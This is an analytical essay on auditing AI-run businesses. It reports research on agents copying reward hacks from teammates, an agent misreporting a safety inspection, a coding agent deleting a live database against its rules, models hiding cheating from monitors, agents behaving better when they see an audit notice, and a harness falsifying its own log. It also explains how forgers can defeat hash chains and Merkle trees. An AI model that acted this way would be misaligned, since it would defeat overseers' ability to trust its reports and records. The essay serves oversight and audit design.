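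Needing accomplices didn't stop these frauds quickly, though. Equity Funding's ran for about nine years and Madoff's for decades. Some of the forgeries also didn't have to be good, since a forger has little need for AI where auditors don't look. The AICPA committee concluded that customary procedures, properly applied, would have had a reasonable chance of detecting Equity Funding's fraud, for instance if the auditors had drawn up the loan list themselves with names and full numbers.

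Easy text and image generation matters more when auditors do examine supporting documents. A current model can prepare a file for every false entry in advance, which Equity Funding's typists never managed. The file can include a convincing scan of a receipt, and the model can check each document against everything already in the files. Because no employees type the files, none can become suspicious of them or, like Secrist, report the fraud after being dismissed.

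Having one system write both the ledgers and the supporting documents helps much less with the parts of a fraud that involve outsiders. To support $24 million in bonds that didn't exist, Equity Funding rented a Chicago office under a name similar to a real bank's, and one of its officers went there to intercept the auditors' letter. The company also owed the other insurers most of each year's premiums on the invented policies and had no policyholders to collect them from. Better paperwork would not have supplied that money, and the company covered the gap by inventing more policies. An accountant estimated for Robertson that a company which sold off false policies with $1 million in premiums in the first year would need to invent $250 million of insurance by the fifth, and more than $3.7 billion in the tenth year alone.

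### Several agents in place of several employees

Companies separate duties so that the employee who approves a payment may not also send it and record it, which means hiding a theft takes at least two people. An AI-run firm could do the same by giving purchasing, payments and bookkeeping to different agents, each with its own permissions. If those permissions are enforced, a confused purchasing agent cannot alter the ledger, which helps prevent accidents. Preventing falsified books also requires the other agents to notice a falsehood and refuse to go along with it. Anthropic's experience with an AI shopkeeper and an AI chief executive, which ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, was not encouraging.

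Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it. Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, they could read a file that showed their teammates' work and whether it had been accepted or rejected. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

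A ledger is a similar file, since it shows every agent which entries were accepted before. If the computing bill is accepted as packaging in March, the agent that handles April's bill has a precedent. This extrapolates from programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but some cheating began without one. When lone agents learned only that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Many companies similarly pay any invoice with a matching order and delivery note, so an agent that lacks a delivery note might write one.

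Vaid's closest equivalent to separation of duties was a reviewer, another agent on the same model that read each submission and accepted or rejected it. It let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but it was a poor deterrent. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that next saw them cheated anyway. In a separate experiment, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and punished the cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%.

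The reviewer did better than the idea of shared blind spots would suggest, but it could read the cheat in the code. A bookkeeping agent often lacks that advantage, and the invoice for the $40,000 sale contains no such evidence.

### Grading how independent a checker is

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose scoring any audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three scales. The principal grade depends on who controls the auditor, from the agent reviewing itself up to an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays. The substrate grade depends on what the auditor's AI shares with the audited one, such as its model, tools and hosting. The evidence grade depends on who could have altered the records without anyone noticing. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it runs the audited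 agent's model on that agent's reports. A model that audits invoices written by its own model family gets 0 for substrate.

The substrate grade rests on a formula for how often two agents miss the same fault. Suppose that each misses a fault with probability p, and that ρ measures how closely their misses coincide, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Then

probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

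If each agent misses 10% of faults (p), both miss 1% of faults when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, in which case the second agent adds nothing. A group of n agents is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a ρ of 0.5, four agents are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise this above two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scales to a purchasing agent that matches orders, invoices and delivery records and reports exceptions. They consider four faults: a supplier's note with hidden instructions that suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret cooperation between the agent and its checker. If the agent alone attests to its own work, the audit finds none of them. In a second arrangement, the company's internal auditors use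 another agent from the same model family and read logs that the AI provider keeps. This arrangement finds and reports 5.9% of the notes and duplicate invoices that the first agent missed, and no cases of the other two faults. An outside firm with another developer's model, a fixed matching program and well-protected records finds at least 77.3% of each kind of fault.

These percentages come from a declared model, not from an experiment in which someone planted faults and counted how many an auditor found. The ranking of the arrangements is more believable than the numbers, which depend on the model's assumptions. The 5.9% follows from assuming that 90% of a same-family agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%, and a less generous assumption about the outside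 firm lowers its 77.3% to 45.8%. The success of Vaid's reviewer suggests that 90% may be far too high for obvious violations.

The example also leaves out the harder case at the wholesaler, where the audited agent has written a complete and consistent set of false documents, which a fixed matching program would pass. Ghanem and Al-Bander's top evidence grade calls for hardware that proves which software produced a record, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the software behaved correctly.

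### Agents from different developers

One possible safeguard is to buy the agents from different developers, so that they don't share a model, and some evidence supports this. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A team that included it would have had at least one member reporting the problem. In CoffeeBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 also refused the sham sales, although Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another developer, went along with them. But a buyer can't safely assume that one developer's models will always be the honest ones. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

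The independence gained this way is partial. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, whose errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth only about two independent judges. That corresponds to a correlation between errors (ρ) of about 0.44. If each agent misses 10% of faults, a second agent with that overlap catches roughly half of what the first misses, whereas a truly independent one would catch 90%. The judges were scoring the output of other models, so the figure may not carry over to auditing. If it does, the choice of model could matter more than the choice of auditor. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team that uses a different model and well-protected records finds at least 51.6% of each kind of fault, while an outside firm that uses the audited agent's own model family can find as little as 8.9%.

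A check by a different model also needs different evidence. At the wholesaler, a payment agent from another developer would help most with the $25,000 bill, because it sends the money and can see that the payee rents out computers. It would also have its own record of the missing $30,000, provided that the bookkeeping agent cannot edit that record. The $40,000 sale involves no payment, so catching it would take an agent or a person who knows what actually left the warehouse. An agent that knows this only from the delivery note will find nothing wrong, whichever company trained it.

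## Management representations when the manager is an AI

Near the end of an audit, the auditor asks the company's managers to sign a representation letter, a written statement about the accounts and the records behind them. Some facts are hard to learn any other way, such as whether the managers plan to close a line of business or know of a debt that appears nowhere in the books. Signing also makes named people answerable for claims they may have made only in conversation. At an AI-run firm, the people who could sign the letter may not have the information it covers, because an AI system holds it.

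### What managers put in the letter

AS 2805, the US standard on management representation letters, requires one in every audit, covering every period in the auditor's report. In the letter, managers accept responsibility for the financial statements and say they believe the statements are fair. They also state that they have made all financial records available, know of no unrecorded transactions, and have disclosed any fraud they know of involving management. ISA 580, the international equivalent, has similar core requirements. The letter is dated on or shortly before the date of the auditor's report so that it also covers events after the year's end.

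If somebody at the example wholesaler signed such a letter, the missing $30,000 payment would contradict the line about unrecorded transactions. Many letters also state that the amounts customers owe are genuine claims, and the invented $40,000 sale would make that statement false. The computing bill is the least likely to make the letter false, because it distorts neither profit nor total spending, and AS 2805 lets managers and auditors agree on a size below which errors in the amounts don't count.

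If managers refuse to sign the representation letter, AS 2805 rules out a clean opinion, and the auditor will ordinarily give no opinion or resign. Under ISA 580, the auditor also cannot give an opinion if they doubt the managers' integrity so much that the managers' core confirmations are unreliable.

*SA 580*, a guide from a regional branch of India's accountancy institute (WIRC of ICAI), gives two practical reasons for getting management's representations in writing. Managers often think harder about a question when they have to answer it on paper, and a manager who changes or omits a requested statement may alert the auditor to a problem. The second reason could hold for an AI too. If it declined to state that the ledger was complete, the auditor would know to check for missing entries.

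In the Irish edition of ISA 580, published by the country's audit regulator, IAASA (2022), written representations from management are necessary information but not sufficient evidence on their own about any of the matters they cover. Under an older UK edition from the FRC, even a reliable representation letter does not change what other evidence the auditor has to gather. The rule guards against the temptation to accept a letter in place of evidence that takes far more work, such as a stock count. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions*, the board began revising ISA 580 in 2004 partly because of concerns that auditors were relying on these letters too much.

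### What a signer stands to lose

A representation letter carries some weight because of who signs it. AS 2805 calls for it to be signed by the managers with overall responsibility for finance and operations, normally the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The auditor must believe they know about the matters in the letter, either directly or through others in the organisation. Signers often add that their statements are true to the best of their knowledge and belief. Under SA 580, the Indian counterpart of ISA 580, an auditor can reasonably accept that wording from people with suitable responsibilities and knowledge, according to Taxmann's *FAQs on Standard on Auditing (SA) 580*.

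Managers who mislead an auditor also risk legal penalties. An SEC rule prohibits directors and officers of public companies from making materially false statements to an auditor. In the United Kingdom, anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads a company's auditor on a material point can go to prison for up to two years.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires two further statements from companies that file reports with the SEC. These go to the public with the company's annual and quarterly reports, not to the auditor. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer each certify that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. They must have told the auditor about serious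 weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in them. An AI is legally neither a manager nor an employee, so this requirement, read literally, might not cover an AI's own falsehoods.

Section 302 sets no criminal penalty of its own, although the SEC can sue over a false certification. The criminal penalties are in Section 906, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. It requires a written statement from the chief executive and chief financial officer, "or equivalent thereof", that the report fully complies with securities law. A firm therefore can't avoid the duty by abolishing the two job titles. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the certification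 is wilful.

The word "knowing" makes these penalties hard to apply. Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. His company, HealthSouth, a chain of US rehabilitation hospitals, had inflated its profits for years. Former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified that he was behind the scheme. The defence blamed them, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. At an AI-run firm, prosecutors would have no finance chief to call as a witness, and they would have to use records the AI wrote to prove what the signer knew.

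### Three possible signatures

An AI-run firm will usually have at least one human who can sign the management representations. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, which excludes software and other companies. Its courts also expect directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the business. But a director can meet the natural-person requirement without knowing about the firm's day-to-day purchases.

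Suppose the example wholesaler has one human director, who signs the letter without looking at the books. The signature proves that the director accepted responsibility, but it is no evidence of whether $30,000 left the bank, because the director would have signed either way. An auditor who realised this could not properly accept the letter, since the standards require signers to know about what they confirm. The legal threat is also weaker, because a director who knew nothing has a defence under section 906. Some threat remains, because US courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, and the British offence also covers recklessness, which is closer to signing accounts unread.

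A more careful director would ask the AI for a summary of the year, question it about anything odd, and then sign. The finance chief of a large company does much the same, having seen almost none of the transactions and relying on subordinates, many of whom sign smaller letters of their own. The standards allow this second-hand knowledge. But the director can't compare reports from many subordinates, as a finance chief can, because all the information comes from the AI.

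*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them, and that agents' reports sometimes conceal failures. One AI agent running vending machines reported a safety inspection that never took place. The director's signature therefore proves only that a person asked the AI and received an answer. Keeping the AI's summary would also preserve a record of what it claimed on that date, which would help an investigator later. The signature becomes evidence about the money only if the director compares the summary with something the AI did not write. To check the cash balance, the director could log in to the bank from a separate computer, where the account would show $170,000 instead of the $200,000 in the books.

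The third possibility is that the AI signs. It is the signer most likely to know the facts, and a digital signature could show that whoever controls the firm's key issued the letter. But nobody risks anything when the AI signs. Kolt (2026, *Notre Dame Law Review*) argues that the usual remedies for untrustworthy agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on AI agents, which make decisions people cannot interpret and act at great speed and scale. The AI's letter probably wouldn't count as a management representation, because the standards assume that management consists of people, so an auditor who received nothing else would have to treat the representations as missing.

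A firm could attach the AI's statement to a letter from the director. The auditor would then have a statement informed by knowledge of the facts and a signature from someone who can be imprisoned if the letter is false. Having both is better than having either alone, but an ordinary letter carries weight because the same person knows whether a statement is false and fears the consequences of signing it.

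The AI may also be gone when the auditor needs it again. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment*, an earlier auditor whose report on a past year is reissued alongside newer accounts should obtain an updated representation letter from the former client. By then the client may have switched to another model, whose only information about the earlier year would come from the files. Auditors also accept letters from the successors of human managers, but an investigator can still find and question a former finance chief.

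### Who answers for the AI

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), holds people responsible for the harm AI agents do. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked Ferguson about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. Ferguson refused to treat agents as having wills of their own and compared them to hammers, saying, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes the interview at length.

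Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this the administration's clearest message yet on liability for autonomous agents. However, Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that no rule, statute or court decision backs it. Ferguson also took a narrower view of liability in a 2024 dissent, arguing that a company that supplies an AI tool with lawful uses is liable for a customer's deception only if it knows, or has reason to know, what the customer will do.

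The principle would stop the example wholesaler from blaming its software for the accounts. But the FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices mainly protect consumers, and the SEC polices false books at public companies. Laws that depend on a person's state of mind may leave a gap. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, and that it is legally unclear whether a model's developer or the firm that deployed it is liable for an agent's acts. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent might do what would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable". Section 906 has the same weakness if an AI falsifies the books and no officer knows.

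Ferguson also relies on evidence that an AI-run firm may lack. In the interview, Ferguson said that audit trails had shown supposedly runaway agents doing what people told them to do. That argument holds only if the agent could not alter the trail and had clear instructions, and some cases are less clear-cut. Brinsa describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small software company, in which a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent disobeyed explicit safety rules, but people had left the token where it could find it. Afterwards, the agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated.

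### Whether an AI's own statement is evidence

PocketOS could verify the confession because the data were gone. An auditor usually has to interpret a denial, and how much a denial is worth depends on how often the AI would issue one when it was false. Suppose that the auditor thinks there is a probability π that the ledger omits a payment, and that an AI which has omitted one denies it with probability q. If the AI never admits to an omission that didn't happen, then

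probability of an omission after a denial = πq / (πq + 1 − π)

With π at 10%, a denial from an AI that would always deny wrongdoing (q = 1) leaves the probability at 10%. If the AI would admit it half the time, a denial lowers the probability to 5.3%, and if it would admit it nine times in ten, to 1.1%. An AI's statement can therefore be evidence if somebody has a decent estimate of q for that system in that situation. An admission is much stronger evidence than a denial, although agents that make things up to please people might also confess to things they did not do. The auditor can use an admission as a lead. For example, if the AI says that the $25,000 went on computing, the auditor can ask the supplier to confirm what it sold.

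Developers have tried to lower q through training. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, after its main answer, on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty and scored it separately from the answer, so admitting a violation did not lower the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

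That figure is not q, because it includes all the cases in which the model behaved well. If a model misbehaved in 20% of tests, for example, 4.4% would mean that it hid more than a fifth of its misconduct. A larger difficulty is that the wholesaler's AI has a profit target, and the auditor will correct the accounts if it admits that it invented the sale. The training shows that a model can learn to report misconduct when doing so doesn't conflict with its goals, but not how much of that habit would remain when it does.

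*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* trains agents to flag their own misconduct while they pursue hidden goals, then tests them in 15 environments unlike those used in training, over thousands of runs that often exceeded 100 actions. The training significantly reduced the number of undetected successful attacks and did better than separate monitoring models of similar ability, which worked well when misconduct looked suspicious but were much less dependable when it didn't. This is encouraging for bookkeeping, where a forged invoice can look ordinary. But the owner of an AI-run firm would have to choose a model with this training, and further training to maximize profit could weaken its effect.

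Penalties can also make matters worse. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models an AI that can work honestly, cheat openly, or cheat and conceal it. Here e is the cost of honest work, k the basic cost of cheating and c the extra cost of concealment, all as shares of the reward for a finished task. Trainers detect open cheating with probability d₀ and concealed cheating with probability d_K, and they penalise a share p of the cheats they detect. Then

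concealed cheating pays more than open cheating if p > c / (d₀ − d_K)

honest work pays more than concealed cheating if p > (e − c − k) / d_K

This example uses invented values of 0.5 for e, 0.05 for k and 0.1 for c, and assumes that trainers detect 80% of open cheating but only 20% of concealed cheating. Concealment becomes a better choice than open cheating once trainers penalise more than about 17% of the cheating they detect. Honest work would become the best choice only if they penalised more than 175%, which is impossible, so concealment remains the best choice even if they penalise every cheat they detect. If they detected 60% of concealed cheating, the threshold for honest work would fall to about 58%. These results come from a formula, not from trained models, but an auditor who sees a clean record still has reason to ask how the developer achieved it. The paper suggests running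 a second monitor that was not used in training. If most of the cases flagged by only one monitor are flagged by the second, the model has probably learned to hide from the monitor used in training.

Another approach tries to test a statement by looking inside the model. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as it gave honest and deceptive responses, then tested it in other settings, including one where the model plays a stock trader that hides insider trading from its manager. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the classifier caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. Llama 3.3 is also an old model by now, and an auditor would need access to a model's internals,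 which few companies that rent a model could provide. Because the method looks for deception, it would miss a false statement made by mistake.

### Questioning copies separately

An AI has one advantage over a human witness because an auditor can question many copies of it. They could start ten copies that can't communicate with each other, ask each what the $25,000 bought and who took delivery, and compare the answers. Invented details are hard to keep consistent, which is why detectives also separate suspects. A copy can also answer hundreds of questions without getting tired.

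Economic theory gives the idea some support. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) studies how a designer can get good behaviour from AI agents whose abilities and motives are unknown, and includes a stylised case in which agents behave well because they report on one another. Its general model also accounts for each agent's beliefs about the others. These beliefs are a problem when the agents are identical copies, because a copy that wants to deceive can work out what the other nine will say by asking itself what it would say.

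Suppose again that an AI would deny an omission half the time and that the prior probability of an omission is 10%. One denial reduces that probability to 5.3%. A second denial, from another copy of the AI, reduces it to 2.7% if the copies decide independently, but leaves it at 5.3% if they always give the same answer. Agents built on the same model tend to miss the same errors, so the actual figure is probably closer to 5.3%, though nobody seems to have measured it for questions like these.

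Copies can also agree on a falsehood without any of them lying. A fresh copy of the wholesaler's AI doesn't remember March, so it reads the ledger and the packaging invoice and sincerely reports that the firm bought packaging. Ten copies would only repeat what is in the files. Separate questioning therefore works best on details missing from the files, such as where the boxes are now or why the firm needed so many at once, because a copy without a prepared answer has to invent one. Contradictions between the copies would then be informative, though agreement would still be weak evidence.

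The timing of the auditor's questions also matters. *Blindfold* (2026) cites Gans and Holden's *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026) as showing that random checks deter a self-interested agent only if it cannot learn before it acts whether a check is coming. *Blindfold* also reports an experiment in which a planted instruction told an agent running GPT-4.1 mini to hold back from an attack if it saw an audit notice. The agent carried out the attack in 22.1% of cases without the notice and 14.6% with it, so the audited cases made it look safer than it was. A representation letter gives even more warning, because it comes at the end of every audit and its wording hardly changes. An auditor who questions the AI without notice during the year, before it can know which entries will matter, at least gives it no time to prepare.

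## Hash-chained and signed logs

Tamper-evident logs, like unannounced questions, commit an AI to its account early, one entry at a time. Nobody can stop the party that controls a computer from altering or deleting the files on it, but an outsider who saved a small piece of information from such a log can tell if the log is later altered.

### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function, then

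hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀. Because each hash feeds into the next, the last one depends on every entry in the log.

A toy hash function shows the effect of an edit. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment in dollars, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder, starting from h₀ = 1. The log holds three payments, and a forger later changes the second from $50 to $20.

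| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Payment after the edit | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 19 | $12 | 19 |
| 2 | $50 | 86 | $20 | 56 |
| 3 | $7 | 27 | $7 | 11 |

If the forger changes only the payment, the log still shows a hash of 86 for the second entry, but anyone who repeats the sum gets 56. Correcting that hash creates a mismatch in the third entry, where the log shows 27 but the sum now gives 11. Once the forger has corrected both hashes, the log is consistent again, and only someone who noted the old final hash can detect the edit.

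The toy function is too weak for real use because changing the third payment to $23 would bring the final hash back to 27. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same hash.

Even with a strong hash function, a forger with a computer can recalculate a whole chain of a million entries in seconds. The forger can also cut off the end of the log. If they delete the $7 payment, the first two entries still form a valid chain.

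Signing the final hash prevents anyone without the key from forging a valid log, but whoever holds the key can rebuild the chain and sign the new version. At the example wholesaler, the AI presumably holds the firm's signing key. Its signature would show who produced the log, but not whether an earlier version existed.

### Replacing and erasing keys

Early research on secure logs was mostly about intruders. A hacker who breaks into a server wants to remove the traces of the break-in from its log, and may find that the key protecting the log is stored on the same machine. Bellare and Yee (2001), in work dating back to 1998, and Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed ways to protect the entries made before the break-in.

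In a simple version of the idea, the server and a trusted outside party start with the same secret key. For each entry, the server uses the current key to calculate a tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), that only someone with that key can make or check. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

Suppose an intruder arrives after entry 500 and finds key 501. To change entry 300 and give it a valid tag, the intruder would need key 300, but the server has erased that key and the intruder cannot reverse the hash function to recover it. The outside party can still calculate every key from the first one and check every tag.

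The intruder can write anything from entry 501 onwards. They can also delete the last hundred entries, so the server appears to have stopped at entry 400, but they cannot write replacements because the keys for those entries are gone. The outside party needs another way to know how long the log should be.

The scheme assumes that the logger is honest at first and erases its keys. An AI that plans to rewrite its books could keep a copy of the first key. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead treats the logger as untrustworthy from the start, which suits an AI-run firm better. Key replacement is still useful if the harness keeps the log and the agent later breaks into it. It also helps when a less honest AI takes over the firm from an honest one, because the second cannot rewrite the first one's entries.

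### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain takes a lot of data. To prove that one old entry leads to the current final hash, the firm has to supply everything logged in between.

A Merkle tree makes such proofs short. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. With four entries whose hashes are a, b, c and d,

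root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the firm gives the auditor the entry and the hashes d and H(a, b). The auditor calculates c from the entry, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the final result with the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype used about 3 KB of data to prove that a random event was present, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

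*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies the best-known use of these trees, which is public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the specification as an experimental protocol.

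Merkle trees can also prove that a search result is complete. In a design by Crosby and Wallach, each point in the tree carries a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment, and the hashes cover these summaries. If an auditor asks for every payment over $20,000, the firm can skip a branch only if its summary shows no payment that large, so it can't omit a matching payment undetected. This would help with a common audit problem, an incomplete list exported from a complete system. At the wholesaler, the search would return the $25,000 "packaging" payment and prove that the log holds no other payment over $20,000. The proof would be correct but would not reveal the $30,000, which the AI never logged.

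The firm still calculates the root itself. It can build another tree from different entries and present its root to the next auditor, who can't detect the substitution unless someone kept the first root.

### Proving that a log has only grown

An auditor who kept an old root can ask for proof that the current log extends the old one. Suppose the auditor noted the root H(a, b) when the log had two entries, and the log now has four. The firm supplies H(c, d), and the auditor hashes the old root together with it. If the result equals the new root, the first two entries haven't changed. This kind of proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries under the Certificate Transparency rules.

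This stops the two attacks that a bare chain allows. A firm that recalculates the log from the start can't make it consistent with the old root, and a firm that cuts off the end can't explain why the log is now shorter. The protection covers only entries under a root that someone recorded and later checks. Crosby and Wallach point out that a logger who knows nobody will examine a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers, so they suggest checking roots at random. If an auditor checks 10% of roots, a single act of tampering has a 90% chance of going undetected, but fifty separate acts have only about a 0.5% chance of all going undetected.

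A dishonest firm can also keep two logs. It could show its bank a log that includes the $40,000 sale, to support a loan application, and show the tax authority one that leaves it out. Each log only grows, so each passes its own checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that different users can get inconsistent views of a misbehaving log. Their protocol has no remedy for this, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

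### Timestamps and witnesses

Detecting two versions of a log requires someone outside the firm to hold its checkpoints (signed roots that include the log's entry count). A timestamping service is the simplest choice. The firm sends it a hash, and the service adds the time and signs both. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described the method in 1991. According to *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), such a stamp supports the claim that a record existed by the stamped time. It doesn't establish exactly when the recorded event happened.

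*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes that firms keep their logs private but send signed checkpoints to an outside party on an announced schedule. A forger can then backdate an entry by at most the interval between checkpoints plus the time the outside party takes to process one, which is 25 hours if checkpoints are daily and processing takes an hour. Because the schedule is announced, a missing checkpoint is also a warning.

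A timestamping service will stamp two contradictory checkpoints, but a witness compares each new checkpoint with the last one it accepted from that log. It signs only if it receives valid proof that the new checkpoint extends the old one. Under Mih's rules, a witness that finds a mismatch must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence that someone changed the log, not as an error to retry. A witness that the firm runs itself doesn't count. Witnesses receive only checkpoints, so the firm doesn't have to show them its customers or prices.

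One witness is not enough. A witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented conflicting versions of the log to that witness, as participants pointed out in a 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project. The technical specification *tlog cosignature* therefore has readers check for signatures from a minimum number of witnesses.

Suppose that there are n witnesses and every reader requires signatures from t of them. Two conflicting logs need 2t signatures in total, so

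witnesses who must sign both versions ≥ 2t − n

With five witnesses and three required signatures, at least one witness would have to sign both versions of the log, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest. This protection fails if readers rely on different lists of witnesses, because the firm could then show each version to a separate group of witnesses.

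Witnesses also limit the damage from a stolen signing key. The thief can sign new checkpoints but cannot change the history that the witnesses already hold.

### Checkpoints on a blockchain

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and measured a system that combines most of these tools for AI agents. For each action, the recorder notes what the agent proposed, which rules the system checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also records the information the agent had used, the software versions, and any other agent that had delegated the task. It chains the entries and puts each batch of 100 into a Merkle tree. It then combines the tree's root, Mₜ, with the result for the previous batch:

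Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

The recorder writes Rₜ to a public blockchain, a database that many computers maintain together so that no single party can easily rewrite it. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next result no longer matches the remaining records.

The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The version of the system with plain logs never detected the change. The table shows how often each version did.

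| What the forger did | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Produced a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect changes to the final entry or its deletion, because no later hash depended on that entry. The high scores in the first two columns assume a fairly careless forger. One who recalculated every later hash would have passed the check, and an AI that keeps its own log could easily do that. The last row is the most relevant to an AI-run firm, and only the outside checkpoints helped there.

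Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The researchers measured how much computation each checkpoint used on a test network and estimated the fees at assumed prices. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, checkpoints would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one event per second, a forger would have at most 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before the next checkpoint. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the $2.30 fee to $22.95.

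A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a timestamping service or an outside log may be cheaper and simpler when a firm and its auditor can choose one in advance. In most audits they can, since the auditor could collect a checkpoint every evening.

The blockchain also holds only hashes. If the firm loses or destroys the entries, the checkpoints prove that a log existed but not what it contained. A firm can delay a checkpoint to give itself more time to rewrite entries, so somebody has to notice the delay. If an agent bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for that action. The researchers say that completeness was not a goal.

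### Three false records in a perfect chain

If the wholesaler's AI entered every record in a Merkle tree within a second, sent hourly checkpoints to five honest witnesses, and never lost a key, its three false records would still pass every check. The $30,000 payment has no entry, so no hash covers it. The $40,000 sale has an entry, an order, a delivery note and an invoice, and the firm can prove that all of them were in the log within about an hour of the AI writing them. The log also preserves the $25,000 packaging invoice unaltered. In a test by Dai and colleagues, a harness falsified its own log and the hash chain still verified.

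The seals could even make the false records more convincing. An auditor who sees a tick beside the delivery note may take it as evidence that somebody delivered the goods, when it shows only that the note hasn't changed. Brömme warns that logs can mislead in this way unless their keepers state exactly which claim each seal supports. Mih's draft forbids firms from presenting a witness's signature as evidence that a record is accurate.

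The chain would reveal a later change to an entry. If the AI had correctly recorded the $25,000 as computing in March and replaced the entry in April, the new log would not match the March checkpoints.

### Why no seal can prove completeness

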